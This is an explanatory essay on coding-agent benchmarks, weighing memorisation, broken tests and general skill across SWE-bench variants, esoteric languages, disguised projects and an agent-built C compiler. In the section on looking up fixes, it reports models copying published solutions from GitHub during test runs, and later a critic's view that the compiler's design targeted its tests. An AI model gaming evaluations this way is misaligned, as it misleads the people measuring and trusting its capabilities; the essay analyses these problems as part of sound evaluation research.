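OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training. Its evidence doesn't establish this, because it did not report what any model would have scored without the tasks it remembered. The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, which gives a rough idea of how much outside knowledge could have raised GPT-5.2's score. But GPT-5.2 may have passed some of them by lucky guesses, and memory may also have helped it with other tasks.

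### Tests that depend on an unstated name

Remembering a function's name can help an agent pass a test even if it writes all the code itself. In one task in SWE-bench Verified, the agent has to make a diagram tool read Python's type annotations. The developers' solution included a function called `get_annotation`, and their tests import it by that name, which the issue never mentions. If an agent solves the problem correctly but names the function `read_annotation`, the tests will fail before they check what the code does.

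*What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) measured this problem on SWE-Milestone, a benchmark in which agents carry out successive stages of development on seven projects. Ding built a tool that lists every name, file path and fixed value that a test depends on and checks whether an agent could have learned each one from the task. Of 98 stages, 25 had a test that depended on a name or path agents could neither read nor infer.

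Ding compared "build units", the parts of a project that compile together. Units with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, while comparable units without one failed in 48.4%. The affected units might have been harder in other ways too, so Ding ran a more direct test. Removing one hidden name from the developers' own solution stopped the unit's tests from compiling in 126 of 128 cases.

The other 19.4% of runs passed, although the agent supposedly had no way to infer the name. Some agents probably remembered it, and others may have guessed it. About one in nine of the dependencies the tool flags is a false alarm, so some of these names may also have been easy to infer.

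The affected tests favoured agents that reproduced the original names. Removing these tests changed the scores within individual projects but left the ranking of the models essentially the same.

How often the problem occurs depends on how the benchmark's designers write the tasks. Across four other benchmarks, Ding found it in at least a third of the tasks whose descriptions were release notes or language-model summaries, but in almost none of the tasks that people had screened or written to match the tests.

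Telling agents the missing names does not always solve the problem. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) tested different selections of hidden names as hints, and agents given longer lists did not consistently solve more tasks. Agents evidently fail many of these tasks for other reasons too.

Unstated names also complicate a common check for memorisation, which is to rename things in a task and see whether the score drops. *ALIAS* (2026) tried this with TLA+, a language for describing the design of software systems. Renaming lowered Claude Opus 4.8's score from 28.3% to 18.2%. But most of the drop occurred because the grading required names that the task description never gave, so it is not evidence that the model had memorised the designs.

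Most of the language comparisons described earlier are less exposed to this fault, because their tests run the finished program without referring to its internal functions. Pooled benchmarks are more exposed, and the effect may differ between languages. In Go or Rust, one missing name can stop a whole group of tests from compiling. In Python, a missing name often causes only the test that uses it to fail, unless the test file imports the name at the top, as happened with `get_annotation`.

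### What repairing SWE-Bench Pro changed

When OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, whose 731 public tasks come from 11 projects in Python, Go and JavaScript or TypeScript. Its fixes are much longer than those in Verified, at about 170 lines per task. When OpenAI had questioned models about the Pro tasks, it had found fewer and milder signs that they remembered the answers, and no model had reproduced a complete fix.

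The recommendation lasted less than five months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Agents investigated them, and a researcher made the final decision on each, judging 200 to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers separately reviewed each of the 286 and found 249 broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. Some tests were too strict, others were too lenient, and some task descriptions were incomplete or misleading.

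By then the best model was passing 80.3% of the tasks, which is more than it could have earned from sound tasks alone. By the engineers' count, 65.9% of the tasks were sound, and in another 9.4% the main fault was that the tests were too lenient. An agent that passed all of these would score

65.9 + 9.4 = 75.3%.

At least five points of the 80.3% must therefore have come from tasks where a strict test or a poor description should have made a correct solution likely to fail. Using the lower count of broken tasks, the minimum is 3.6 points. The agents may have guessed what the tests required, worked it out from nearby code, remembered it or looked it up.

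In October 2026, Dan, Da and colleagues released a repaired version of the benchmark, described in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. They fixed 391 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. When a hidden test checked for behaviour that the instructions did not state, engineers added the behaviour to the instructions without saying how the developers had implemented it. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the fix, then wrote a solution from the new instructions. They kept the repair only if that solution passed.

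| Model | All 642 tasks | 51 hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.1% | 92.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 88.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9% | 58.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87.2% | 52.9% |

Many of the earlier failures were clearly caused by flaws in the benchmark. In one task, a security scanner had to list the applications on a Mac. The hidden test required the name "Sample", but the instructions gave agents no reason to shorten "Sample.app". No agent had passed the original version, but all five systems tried on the repaired version passed. Dan and colleagues examined 27 repairs to instructions. For 18 of them, every agent had failed the original task, and all the leading systems now solve 15 of those 18 tasks.

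These 18 cases also show how limited memory can be. The developers' fixes were public before the models were released, but no agent supplied the missing detail until the instructions stated it. The sample is biased because the search for faults focused partly on tasks that agents had failed, so it cannot be used to estimate how often agents succeed by remembering a fix.

Clearer instructions should also make memorisation less useful, because an agent doesn't need to recall details that are already in the instructions. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that models may still have memorised the fixes. The leading scores are so close to 100% that the benchmark can barely measure whether memorisation helps.

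### Looking up the fix

An agent can also find the published fix while it is working. The copy of the project it is given has sometimes included the project's later history, and an agent with internet access can go to the project's website. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis removed SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after some models copied fixes from project histories.

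Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied the published solution word for word from GitHub in 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of those tasks, about two thirds, so it often didn't need to copy. The 114 it no longer solved make up about 16% of the benchmark, a much larger effect than anyone has demonstrated for remembered answers.

Preventing a model from looking up answers during a test takes different precautions from preventing it from remembering them. According to *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), whether a model finds answers during the test depends on the particular run, so nobody can rule it out when a benchmark is released. Experimenters can prevent most lookups by cutting off internet access and removing the project's later history, but neither step affects what a model learned in training. The file-naming test and OpenAI's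 questioning gave models no way to look anything up, so their results are evidence about memory. Older agent scores on these benchmarks may reflect both lookup and memory.

### Does memory change the order of the models?

Some checks have found little sign of remembered answers. In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) gave agents 284 tasks, including writing tests and reorganising code. They compared the agents' work on those two kinds of task with the reference solutions and found no clear evidence that solutions had leaked. This is reassuring about SWE Atlas but is weak evidence about bug-fixing benchmarks, because engineers wrote the SWE Atlas problems specially for it, and in many cases there may have been no published answer to remember. Comparing text would also miss an answer that the model had restyled.

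Cuadron and Gupta's November 2026 study is more relevant because its tasks follow the public history of 140 Python projects. Each test is a chain of 20 requests. The agent handles each request in a new conversation, builds on the code it has already written, and never learns whether it passed. On average, the ten agents completed 95% of the requests when they attempted them individually, but only 51% of the chains, mainly because they built on mistakes they had not noticed.

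The three models that copied most in *E2E-SWE* finished far apart in this ranking. Claude Opus 5 came second, completing 61.6% of the chains, Claude Fable 5 came fourth with 51.5%, and Claude Opus 4.8 came last with 39.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had shown no extensive copying, completed 45.2%. These results do not suggest that the ranking depended on memory, but the evidence is weak because the two benchmarks use different projects and a chain score can reflect either memory or skill.

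A modest effect of memory would also be hard to detect, because the models in third to seventh place are within three points of one another and each score has a margin of error of about six points. Memory may help less in a long chain of requests than in a single repair, because by the tenth request the agent's code has probably diverged from the original and a remembered fix may no longer fit.

Weak tests have a much clearer effect on rankings. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests for 251 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The scores of the top five agents fell by an average of 14.56 points, all of the top 30 agents changed rank, and the leader dropped to fifth. The agents lost points for incorrect code that the original tests had accepted, whether or not they had remembered any answers. METR found that even a correct fix may not be good enough for a project's maintainers.

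Differences at the top of the original leaderboard meant little in any case. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) tested 29 pairs of leading entries and could not reliably rank one entry above the other in any pair. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) places 13 models in a joint lead as of February 2026.

When scores are this close, remembered answers could still put one model ahead of a rival that lacks the same knowledge. The 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved added 6.2 points to its score on SWE-bench Verified, slightly more than the 6.0 points the record had gained in the preceding six months. OpenAI did not report how other models did on those 31 tasks, so we can't tell whether this happened.

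Nobody has run an equivalent test on bug fixes for a ranking of programming languages. SWE-bench Verified and Cuadron and Gupta's chains are entirely in Python. Liang and colleagues included 75 tasks in C#, but those came from different projects, so a lower score in C# could reflect the language, the projects or how well the models remembered them.

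## How do agents do on languages and programs they cannot have memorised?

The strongest agents of early 2026 solved nearly all of a set of short problems in languages with very little public code, as long as they could run and correct their programs. Scores are usually lower on private or newly published software, but those tasks may just be harder, so the drop doesn't measure how much memorisation helps on familiar software. In the best-controlled experiment, disguising familiar projects without changing what they do lowered scores by 6 to 14 percentage points. No experiment has tested whether agents score similarly across languages because they restyle memorised code or because they have general programming skill.

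### From 0% to 100% in Whitespace

The 80 problems in *EsoLang-Bench* range from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. The best models solve all of them in Python and JavaScript. The same problems are very awkward to solve in the benchmark's five esoteric languages. Brainfuck has eight commands, four of which move along a row of memory cells or change a cell's value by one. A Befunge-98 program is a grid in which execution can change direction. Whitespace uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks, Shakespeare programs read like the script of a play, and Unlambda builds everything from a few basic functions.

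In the original experiment, from March 2026, Sharma and Chopra tested five models without an agent's tools. The models received the language's documentation, and in some conditions they had up to five attempts and saw their program's output after each one. The best score in any esoteric language was 11.2%, by GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98, and every problem it solved there came from the easiest quarter. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised scores by an average of only 0.8 points. No model solved any problem in Whitespace. The models kept adding visible characters, which the language does not allow.

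Sharma and Chopra mainly blame the low scores on a shortage of training data. They argue that difficulty alone can't explain the scores, because models have solved olympiad mathematics problems and write good Rust. But keeping track of thousands of identical symbols is a different kind of difficulty from mathematics. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that a firm answer would require invented languages of equal complexity, with different amounts of each in the training data.

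Three months later, Sharma and colleagues gave the same problems to coding agents. They left out Unlambda because its programs ran too slowly. Each agent worked through all 80 problems in one session and could keep files from one problem to the next. The table shows the percentage of problems each agent solved in its first session and the number of GitHub repositories tagged with each language's name.

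| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (highest effort) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 |
| *Tagged repositories* | *125* | *11* | *86* | *2,028* |

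GPT-5.4's score in Whitespace rose from 0% to 100% at the same effort setting. The earlier score therefore reflected what the model could write with little chance to experiment, and was a poor guide to what it could do as an agent.

The table is also evidence that the amount of public code does not decide the score. Brainfuck has about 180 times as many tagged repositories as Shakespeare, but five of the six agents did better in Shakespeare. How hard a language is to write seems to matter more once an agent can run its code.

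### Writing one language by way of another

The strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate Brainfuck and Befunge-98 code instead of writing it directly, though nothing in the prompt suggested this. Sharma and colleagues call the technique metaprogramming.

A small invented example shows why this helps. In Brainfuck, `+` adds one to the current memory cell, `-` subtracts one, and `.` prints the character with that number. This Python function writes a Brainfuck program that prints any short text:

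```python
def brainfuck_for(text):
    code, cell = "", 0
    for letter in text:
        change = ord(letter) - cell
        code += ("+" if change > 0 else "-") * abs(change) + "."
        cell = ord(letter)
    return code
```

For "Hi", the Python program writes 72 plus signs, a full stop, 33 more plus signs and another full stop. Someone writing this by hand would have to count the symbols, and count again after changing a letter. The program counts them automatically and can be reused for other text.

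The agents' generators did the same for arithmetic, decimal numbers and branching. When Opus 4.6 had to add two integers in Brainfuck, it first wrote a 1,884-byte program by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator whose 24,500-byte output passed every hidden test.

When Sharma and colleagues banned generators, Opus 4.6 solved 27 of the 80 Brainfuck problems, down from 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29, down from 79. The agents recovered most of that loss when they were allowed to write generators in a familiar language other than Python. Opus solved 63 problems with JavaScript and 55 with Rust, and GPT-5.4 solved 77 and 79.

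A written description of the strategy was not enough for weaker agents. Sonnet 4.6 still solved only 12 of 80 Brainfuck problems with it. A small library of working helper code, with no solutions in it, raised that score to 64 and raised GPT-5.4 mini's from 5 to 53, but Haiku 4.5 only went from 4 to 7. This suggests that a company with its own internal language would help an agent much more by providing working tools than a guide to good practice, at least if the agent is strong enough to use them.

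Ordinary benchmarks would not help that company much in choosing a model. The six agents score between 73.0% and 79.6% on SWE-bench Verified, but their averages across the four esoteric languages range from 11.3% to 99.7%. Kimi K2.5 has the lowest average on the esoteric languages despite scoring mid-range on SWE-bench Verified.

The experiment's use of unfamiliar languages rules out only the recall of finished solutions in those languages. The problems are standard exercises with many public solutions in Python, and an agent that remembers one and builds a tool to translate it into Brainfuck is still relying on memorised code.

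### Could a new language suit agents better?

If agents can learn a language during a session, a new language may succeed despite a shortage of public code. In *A Language For Agents*, Ronacher (2026) expects more new languages for this reason. Ronacher concedes that agents do much better in languages they were trained on, but argues that tools and stability matter too. In Ronacher's experience, agents with the right documentation manage passably in Zig, even though it has little public code and changes often. Ronacher also finds that they struggle to build Mac and iPhone applications in Swift, a well-represented language, because the build tools are hard to use.

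The argument also depends on code becoming easier to produce. A new language is normally held back by its lack of libraries, but an agent can port them from other languages. For example, Ronacher had an agent write an Ethernet driver in JavaScript when versions already existed in Rust, C and Go. In this case, the agent's ability to adapt existing code helps the user.

A language designed for agents would have familiar syntax and make code easy to understand from a few files. Types would be written out in the code, a simple search would find where each function comes from, and one command would report every error. Ronacher would avoid macros, which generate code that the reader doesn't see, and aliases, which give one thing several names.

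The helper-library experiment somewhat supports this argument, since better tools made up for most of Sonnet's difficulty with Brainfuck. Esoteric languages are also difficult on purpose, so agents should do better with a language designed to be easy.

There is more evidence against choosing a new language. Agents generally did poorly in obscure languages in Luu's zstd and Pandoc comparisons, which used large programs rather than short exercises. A new language would also start without the artificial training exercises that AI companies probably create for popular ones. If agents cope by generating code in the new language from Python, its users lose the readable code that was supposed to be its advantage. Ronacher suggests measuring how many edits and attempts agents need for common tasks, but offers no such measurements for a new language, so a team that chose one now would be relying on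 a plausible argument.

### A lower score without less familiar code

The main difficulty in testing agents on unfamiliar programs is finding a fair comparison, because harder tasks can also lower scores substantially. In *FeatureBench*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed working features from 24 Python packages and asked agents to write them again, either inside the package or from scratch. Claude Opus 4.5 resolved 11.0% of the 200 tasks, compared with 74.4% on SWE-bench.

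Memory is unlikely to explain this 63-point gap, because Opus 4.5 had plenty of opportunity to learn the missing code from the FeatureBench packages, which are public and widely downloaded. The tasks are much bigger, however, each requiring more than 100 lines of code, compared with an average of 14 for a fix in SWE-bench Verified. Opus 4.5 passed 43% of the tests for the missing features, on average, so many of its failed attempts partly worked.

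If Zhou and colleagues had used private packages, the same result would have looked like proof that models depend on memorised code. A lower score on unfamiliar software is therefore weak evidence of this unless the familiar and unfamiliar tasks are equally hard.

### Private and newly published software

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) tested models on public tasks and on 276 tasks made from the private code of 18 startups. GPT-5 resolved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the private ones.

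Different run limits may explain part of this gap. The paper gives a limit of 50 turns per task, but Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard attributes most of the same public scores to runs with up to 250 turns and no cost limit. If the private runs stopped at 50, agents had far fewer turns to solve the private tasks. Scale Labs, the company's research site, reported much smaller gaps for the first runs, with GPT-5 falling from 23.1% on public tasks to 14.9% on private ones, and Claude Opus 4.1 from 22.7% to 17.8%.

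The newest figures come from MorphLLM, a company that sells access to AI models. It copied the figures from Scale AI's leaderboards in September 2026. The table shows the three models that ran on both sets of tasks in mini-swe-agent, a newer harness.

| Model | Public tasks | Private tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 points |
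| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 points |

The private scores have a margin of error of about six points, so these drops are probably real. But nobody matched the difficulty of the two sets. The private projects may be larger or more poorly documented, and more of their tasks may be broken. OpenAI audited only the public tasks for this.

Memory is also a less obvious explanation because Deng and colleagues chose public projects with licences that they expected to discourage AI companies from training on the code. If the licences had fully prevented this, models would have memorised neither set, and something else would explain the whole gap. They probably did not, since OpenAI found mild signs that models remembered some of the public tasks.

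Tests on tasks that appeared after a model's training give similar results and have the same weakness. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that keeps adding recent bug fixes. All 110 were newer than the model. It solved 17.3% of them, compared with 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified. But the Verified tasks were screened in a way that should make them easier, and the researchers did not match the two sets for difficulty.

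New tasks can still help compare models. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 52.9% and Opus 4.5 at 43.8%. On SWE-bench Verified, they scored 80.8% and 80.9% respectively. The older benchmark may have failed to show a real improvement, but the newer test appears to have only 48 tasks, which is too few to be sure.

### The same projects in disguise

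Chen and colleagues also found a way to keep the task the same while making the project less recognisable. They altered the projects in SWE-bench Verified in four ways:

1. They reworded the description of the bug.
2. They renamed the project's files, functions and classes. Where Django has a class called `QuerySet`, the agent might see `LedgerSuite`.
3. They changed the order of the functions in the files that the fix would affect.
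4. They rewrote the code around the bug in a different form, keeping the bug.

Software between the agent and the project translated the new names to the original ones and back, so the project still ran normally. For the third and fourth changes, the researchers kept a version only if the existing tests still passed and the bug was still there. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved.

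| Model | Original | New names only | Rewritten code only | All four changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8 | 66.8 | 70.0 | 66.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 40.4 | 44.6 | 35.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 37.2 | 43.4 | 36.2 |

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the largest drop, from 56.7% to 42.3%, but Chen and colleagues tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorisation. None of the four was a leading model by late 2026.

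This comparison matches difficulty much better than the others because every agent faced the same bugs in both versions. The disguise could still make the work harder, even for someone who had never seen the project, because a good name tells a programmer what a class does, and `LedgerSuite` is a worse name than `QuerySet` for a set of database queries.

To check this, Chen and colleagues disguised the 110 newer SWE-rebench tasks too. GPT-5.4-mini scored 17.3% with or without the disguise, which they take as evidence that the disguise doesn't make tasks harder. The numbers are too small to support much confidence. A score of 17.3% is 19 tasks, and if it had fallen in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, the result would have been

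19 × 35.6 / 46.8 ≈ 14.5 tasks.

The check therefore depends on a difference of four or five tasks for one small model. The number of actions the model took is more persuasive evidence. The disguise made GPT-5.4-mini take 76% more actions on the well-known projects but only 8% more on the newer tasks, as one would expect if it had been relying on familiarity with the well-known projects.

The models seem to have learned mostly the layout and vocabulary of these projects. New names alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewriting the code around the bug lowered them by only 1.2 to 2.8. In one Django task, the agent found the same fix in both versions, but took 37 actions in the original and 217 in the disguised one. Across the experiment, most of the extra actions went into exploring the project. DeepSeek-v4-Flash read about three and a half times as many tokens in the disguised projects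 as in the originals. A company with private code may therefore find that agents solve most of the tasks a benchmark leads it to expect, but at a noticeably higher cost.

The drop could understate how much memory helps, because an agent that remembers the logic of a fix can still apply it under new names. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues had people reveal each bug description to the models a little at a time. Every model supplied details of the actual fix or its tests for more than 18% of the tasks before seeing any of the project's code.

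### A board game with unclear rules

Luu's third language comparison came closest to testing a new program in many languages, but it produced no usable scores. Luu wanted a task more like ordinary business software, where the person describing the job seldom writes a precise specification. Board games seemed suitable because their rules usually come from people with no training in writing specifications.

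Scout and Azul were too easy, because models implemented them correctly at the first attempt. Luu chose Guards of Atlantis 2, a more complicated game, partly because the agents' programs could be checked against a working version that Luu had already made, with help from earlier models, to play with friends. The agents received the official rules, an unofficial list of questions and answers, a clearer but incomplete summary, a book of opening moves, and comments from the game's online community. The agents scored about zero in every language.

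The rules are unclear because the designer tells players to read them exactly as written, but some make sense only if players don't. One card lets a player attack a neighbouring unit and then repeat the attack on "a different enemy hero". Read literally, this means the first target must also be a hero, but a note printed on the card clarifies that it need not be. Players are supposed to apply the same correction to other cards that use this wording without the note.

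Unclear rules seem to explain the failure better than novelty does, although the models had probably seen little or no code for this game. Luu reports that models easily implement much more complex games when the rules are clear. People also often misread this game's rules. And the earlier models eventually produced a playable version after Luu told them what to check and which sources to trust when the rules conflicted.

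That last point is the strongest, because the game was at least as novel for the earlier models. The comparison is still imperfect, because the successful version took a month or two of computing, far more than a typical benchmark run, and Luu gives no scores for the complex games with clear rules. Scout and Azul are also inconclusive evidence, because they are simpler and models may have seen other people's versions.

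Unclear rules therefore explain most of the result, but novelty probably made them harder to overcome. A model that had memorised a correct implementation could have used it to resolve the ambiguities, much as GPT-5.2 used what it had memorised of Django. With an unfamiliar game, an agent has only the documents. Hu and colleagues found that agents depended on the specification in a similar way when they rebuilt ordinary programs.

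Rewriting the rules of Guards of Atlantis 2 clearly and running the same agents again could separate the two causes. If the agents still scored near zero, the cause would be novelty or complexity. The existing scores can't show which language is better because they are too close to zero to reveal a difference.

### Do similar scores come from restyling or skill?

Agents could score similarly across languages because they restyle memorised code, as in the objection, or because they have general programming skill. The table compares what each explanation predicts.

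| Task | If agents restyle remembered code | If agents rely on general skill | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous program, common languages | Similar scores | Similar scores | Similar scores |
| Famous program, rare language | Lower if the agent writes the language badly | Lower if the agent writes the language badly | Mostly lower |
| Standard problem, esoteric language | Success if the agent can translate | Success if the agent can learn the language | Strong agents succeed |
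| New program, common languages | Lower scores, possibly with gaps between languages | Similar scores, at a level that depends on difficulty | No matched comparison |
| New program, rare language | A wider gap than on famous programs | About the same gap as on famous programs | No matched comparison |

The two explanations predict the same results for the first three kinds of task, which account for nearly all the evidence. Luu's zstd and Pandoc results belong in the first two rows. Vals AI's translation results do too, though there the agent can read the original program and doesn't need to remember it. The translation results show that scores can converge without memorised code, but an agent that restyles code well from a file would presumably restyle it well from memory too.

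Only tests on new programs can distinguish between the explanations, and the available results from such tests don't show how performance differs between languages. Chen and colleagues' disguised projects are all in Python. SWE-Bench Pro does not break down its published scores for private tasks by language, and MirrorCode combines its results for common and low-resource languages.

Benchmarks that pool tasks from several languages can't isolate the effect of training data. *SWE-Bench++* (2025) reports that models do better in Python and Java than in Go and C++, and suggests that training data is the likely reason. But Deng and colleagues found that Go was among the better languages in SWE-Bench Pro, along with Python. Go's share of the training data can't explain both results. Compared with the tasks in other languages, the Go tasks are probably easier in SWE-Bench Pro than in SWE-Bench++.

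General skill still seems the more likely explanation for most of the convergence among strong agents. GPT-5.4 worked out how to write correct programs in four languages that have almost no public code, so it should move easily between Python and Rust. Rewriting the code around a bug lowered scores only slightly, which suggests that agents did not depend heavily on the exact code they had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model in Luu's comparisons, built most of the programs in *E2E-SWE* with little verbatim copying.

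This evidence is weakest for zstd and Pandoc, the programs that prompted the objection, because a model may remember their design far better than that of an ordinary project. The explanations also overlap. To turn a remembered C program into correct OCaml, an agent must understand what the C code does, write OCaml well and find its own mistakes. Those are most of the skills it would need to write the program without remembering it. On a new program it would also have to work out the design, and none of these experiments measures how much harder that makes the work in one language than in another.

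## What do the large one-off rebuilding projects show?

In 2026, agents built working versions of very large programs, including a C compiler and a database. They had thorough tests and an existing program to check their work against. The first versions were much slower than the originals, and the models had probably seen the originals' source code in training. These projects show what is possible with good tests, enough money and an expert in charge, but not how often such attempts succeed, because nobody counts the failures.

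### A C compiler for $20,000

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions for a processor. They produced about 100,000 lines of Rust without internet access, over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000. The compiler can build a working Linux for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors, as well as SQLite, Redis and Postgres. It passes 99% of most compiler test suites.

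Carlini specified a few features of the design and left the rest to the agents. Each agent picked a problem, claimed it in a shared file, fixed it and merged the result. Carlini spent the most effort on the tests, collecting existing test suites, writing scripts to build open-source programs, and adding tests for mistakes that kept recurring. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added automatic checks to block such changes.

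This worked well while there were hundreds of separate tests to fix. Linux was a single huge task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug and overwrote one another's repairs. Carlini got them moving again with GCC, the long-established open-source C compiler:

1. The test software compiled most of Linux's files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler.
2. If the resulting system worked, the selected files were not the problem.
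3. If it failed, the software gave some of the selected files back to GCC and tried again.

If one file out of 100 contains a bug, halving the set of possible files each round finds it within seven rounds. With this method, each agent could look for a different bug. Agents rarely get this much help, because few new programs have a finished equivalent that can replace any part of them.

The compiler still falls short of GCC. Its code for the first stage of starting Linux on x86 exceeds 60 kilobytes, and the limit is 32, so it calls GCC for that step. Its assembler and linker, which turn its output into a finished program, were still unreliable, and Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration. The programs it produces run slower than those GCC produces with all optimisation turned off. Carlini tried hard to fix some of these faults, but the fixes often broke something else.

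Carlini had given earlier Claude models the same project. Opus 4.5 was the first to write a compiler that passed large test suites, but that compiler could not build any large real program. Both Opus 4.5 and the later model had presumably trained on GCC's source code, so exposure to that code doesn't explain why only the later model's compiler could build such programs, although the later model may have retained more of the code.

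### Was it a clean-room implementation?

In a clean-room implementation, programmers rebuild software without having seen its source code, so that they can show they didn't copy it. Carlini called Claude's C compiler a clean-room implementation because Claude had no internet access. Critics objected that Claude had almost certainly seen GCC and other C compilers in training, and they are right about the usual meaning of the term. Simon Willison raised the same problem about the rewrite of chardet, where the agent had also consulted one of the original's files. This objection to the label doesn't establish how much of the compiler came from memorised code.

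Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM and its C compiler Clang, read the code and its history. In *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), he concludes that Claude "effectively translated large swaths" of LLVM and GCC into Rust. The compiler uses several LLVM concepts under their original names, such as GetElementPtr and Mem2Reg, and its design documents show detailed knowledge of both projects. Lattner sees nothing wrong with this, because he learned from GCC while building Clang.

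The shared names are strong evidence that Claude knew LLVM's design, because nobody would arrive at them by chance. They are weaker evidence that it remembered LLVM's code, since the design is widely documented and Lattner notes that university courses teach much of it. Lattner's claim about translation is an expert judgement from reading the code, not a measured comparison. Lattner also mentions reports that some standard header files closely resemble existing ones, but some resemblance is unavoidable because C programs rely on those files having particular contents.

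Defenders of the project replied that no such compiler existed in Rust, so Claude had nothing to copy. If so, the agents can't have reproduced a finished program word for word, but they could still have restyled one written in another language, such as GCC or LLVM. Regehr (2026), a compiler researcher, similarly argues that the training data contains many C compilers, perhaps none of them in Rust, but that current models seem very good at translating ideas between languages. Derek Jones, who has written commercial compilers, searched for some of the code's comments elsewhere and found no matches. That is evidence against verbatim copying, but a model that restyled the code would probably have rewritten the comments too.

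The compiler's faults are better evidence against close translation. Unlike GCC, Claude's compiler is not good at making programs fast. In *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler*, Jones found code for a standard optimisation that avoids calculating the same value twice, but the code had no effect on the output in a few tests. Regehr found basic arithmetic errors and does not recall ever finding that kind in GCC. If the agents had translated GCC's code closely, they should have carried over its correct rules.

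The amount of text the agents wrote also suggests a lot of trial and error. They produced 140 million tokens, while the finished compiler is about a million at roughly ten tokens a line, or less than 1% of that. This doesn't rule out memory, because a half-remembered program would also need plenty of repair. Most likely, Claude knew the overall design of a modern compiler from training and got much of the detail right by testing. Finding out how much of the logic came from particular compilers would require a test for functional memorisation, which needs earlier copies of the model.

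### Programs outside the test suite

Lattner thought that several design choices served to pass the tests rather than solve the general problem, and expected the compiler to do badly on other programs. Regehr's experiment is a good check on that prediction. His research group makes Csmith and YARPGen, which generate random C programs to expose compiler errors. In an earlier trial, Claude's compiler had silently produced wrong results for 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs.

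Regehr ran YARPGen, cut each failing program down to a few lines, and asked Codex to fix the cause. The errors were elementary. In C, for example, the `u` in `-8u` marks a number that can't be negative, so the expression normally equals 4,294,967,288, but the compiler could treat it as minus eight. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 new programs from each generator produced no wrong results. The failure rate on such programs is therefore below about 1 in 67,000 with 95% confidence, compared with about 1 in 7 for Csmith before the fixes.

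So the compiler was not hopelessly tied to its tests. However, the generators use only part of C, and Regehr expects more errors in the rest. The repairs also relied on GCC and LLVM for the correct answers.

Jones instead tested the compiler on examples from a book that analyses the C standard sentence by sentence. The compiler handled many rarely used features but accepted many programs that it should have rejected. For example, it allowed arithmetic on whole structures (groups of variables) and two declarations of the same name in one place. Jones finds this unsurprising because the training data is code that compiles, so it contains none of the mistakes a compiler has to report.

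The fault is real, but this explanation is doubtful. Models learn to write compilers largely from the source code of other compilers, which is full of checks for invalid programs. Their training data also includes many questions from programmers whose code would not compile. Carlini's tests seem a more likely cause. Linux, Redis and the other programs that the agents had to build are all valid, so a compiler with no checks could build them. Endoh's agents also left out things that the tests did not require.

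Jones mentions a free collection of tests for the 80 rules in the C standard that a compiler must enforce. Giving agents these tests would be an easy way to compare the two explanations. If they quickly added the missing checks, the original test suite was the reason the checks were missing, but if they struggled, Jones's explanation would be more plausible. GCC has these checks, so their absence is also further evidence against close translation.

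### An emulator written from notes

Salvatore Sanfilippo, a programmer who writes as antirez, thought the compiler experiment was run under the wrong conditions. He thought keeping the agents offline made sense, but that a human clean-room team would study the processor's documentation and compiler research before starting. He therefore had Claude Code write an emulator for the Z80, a processor used in many 1980s home computers, under conditions meant to be closer to clean-room work.

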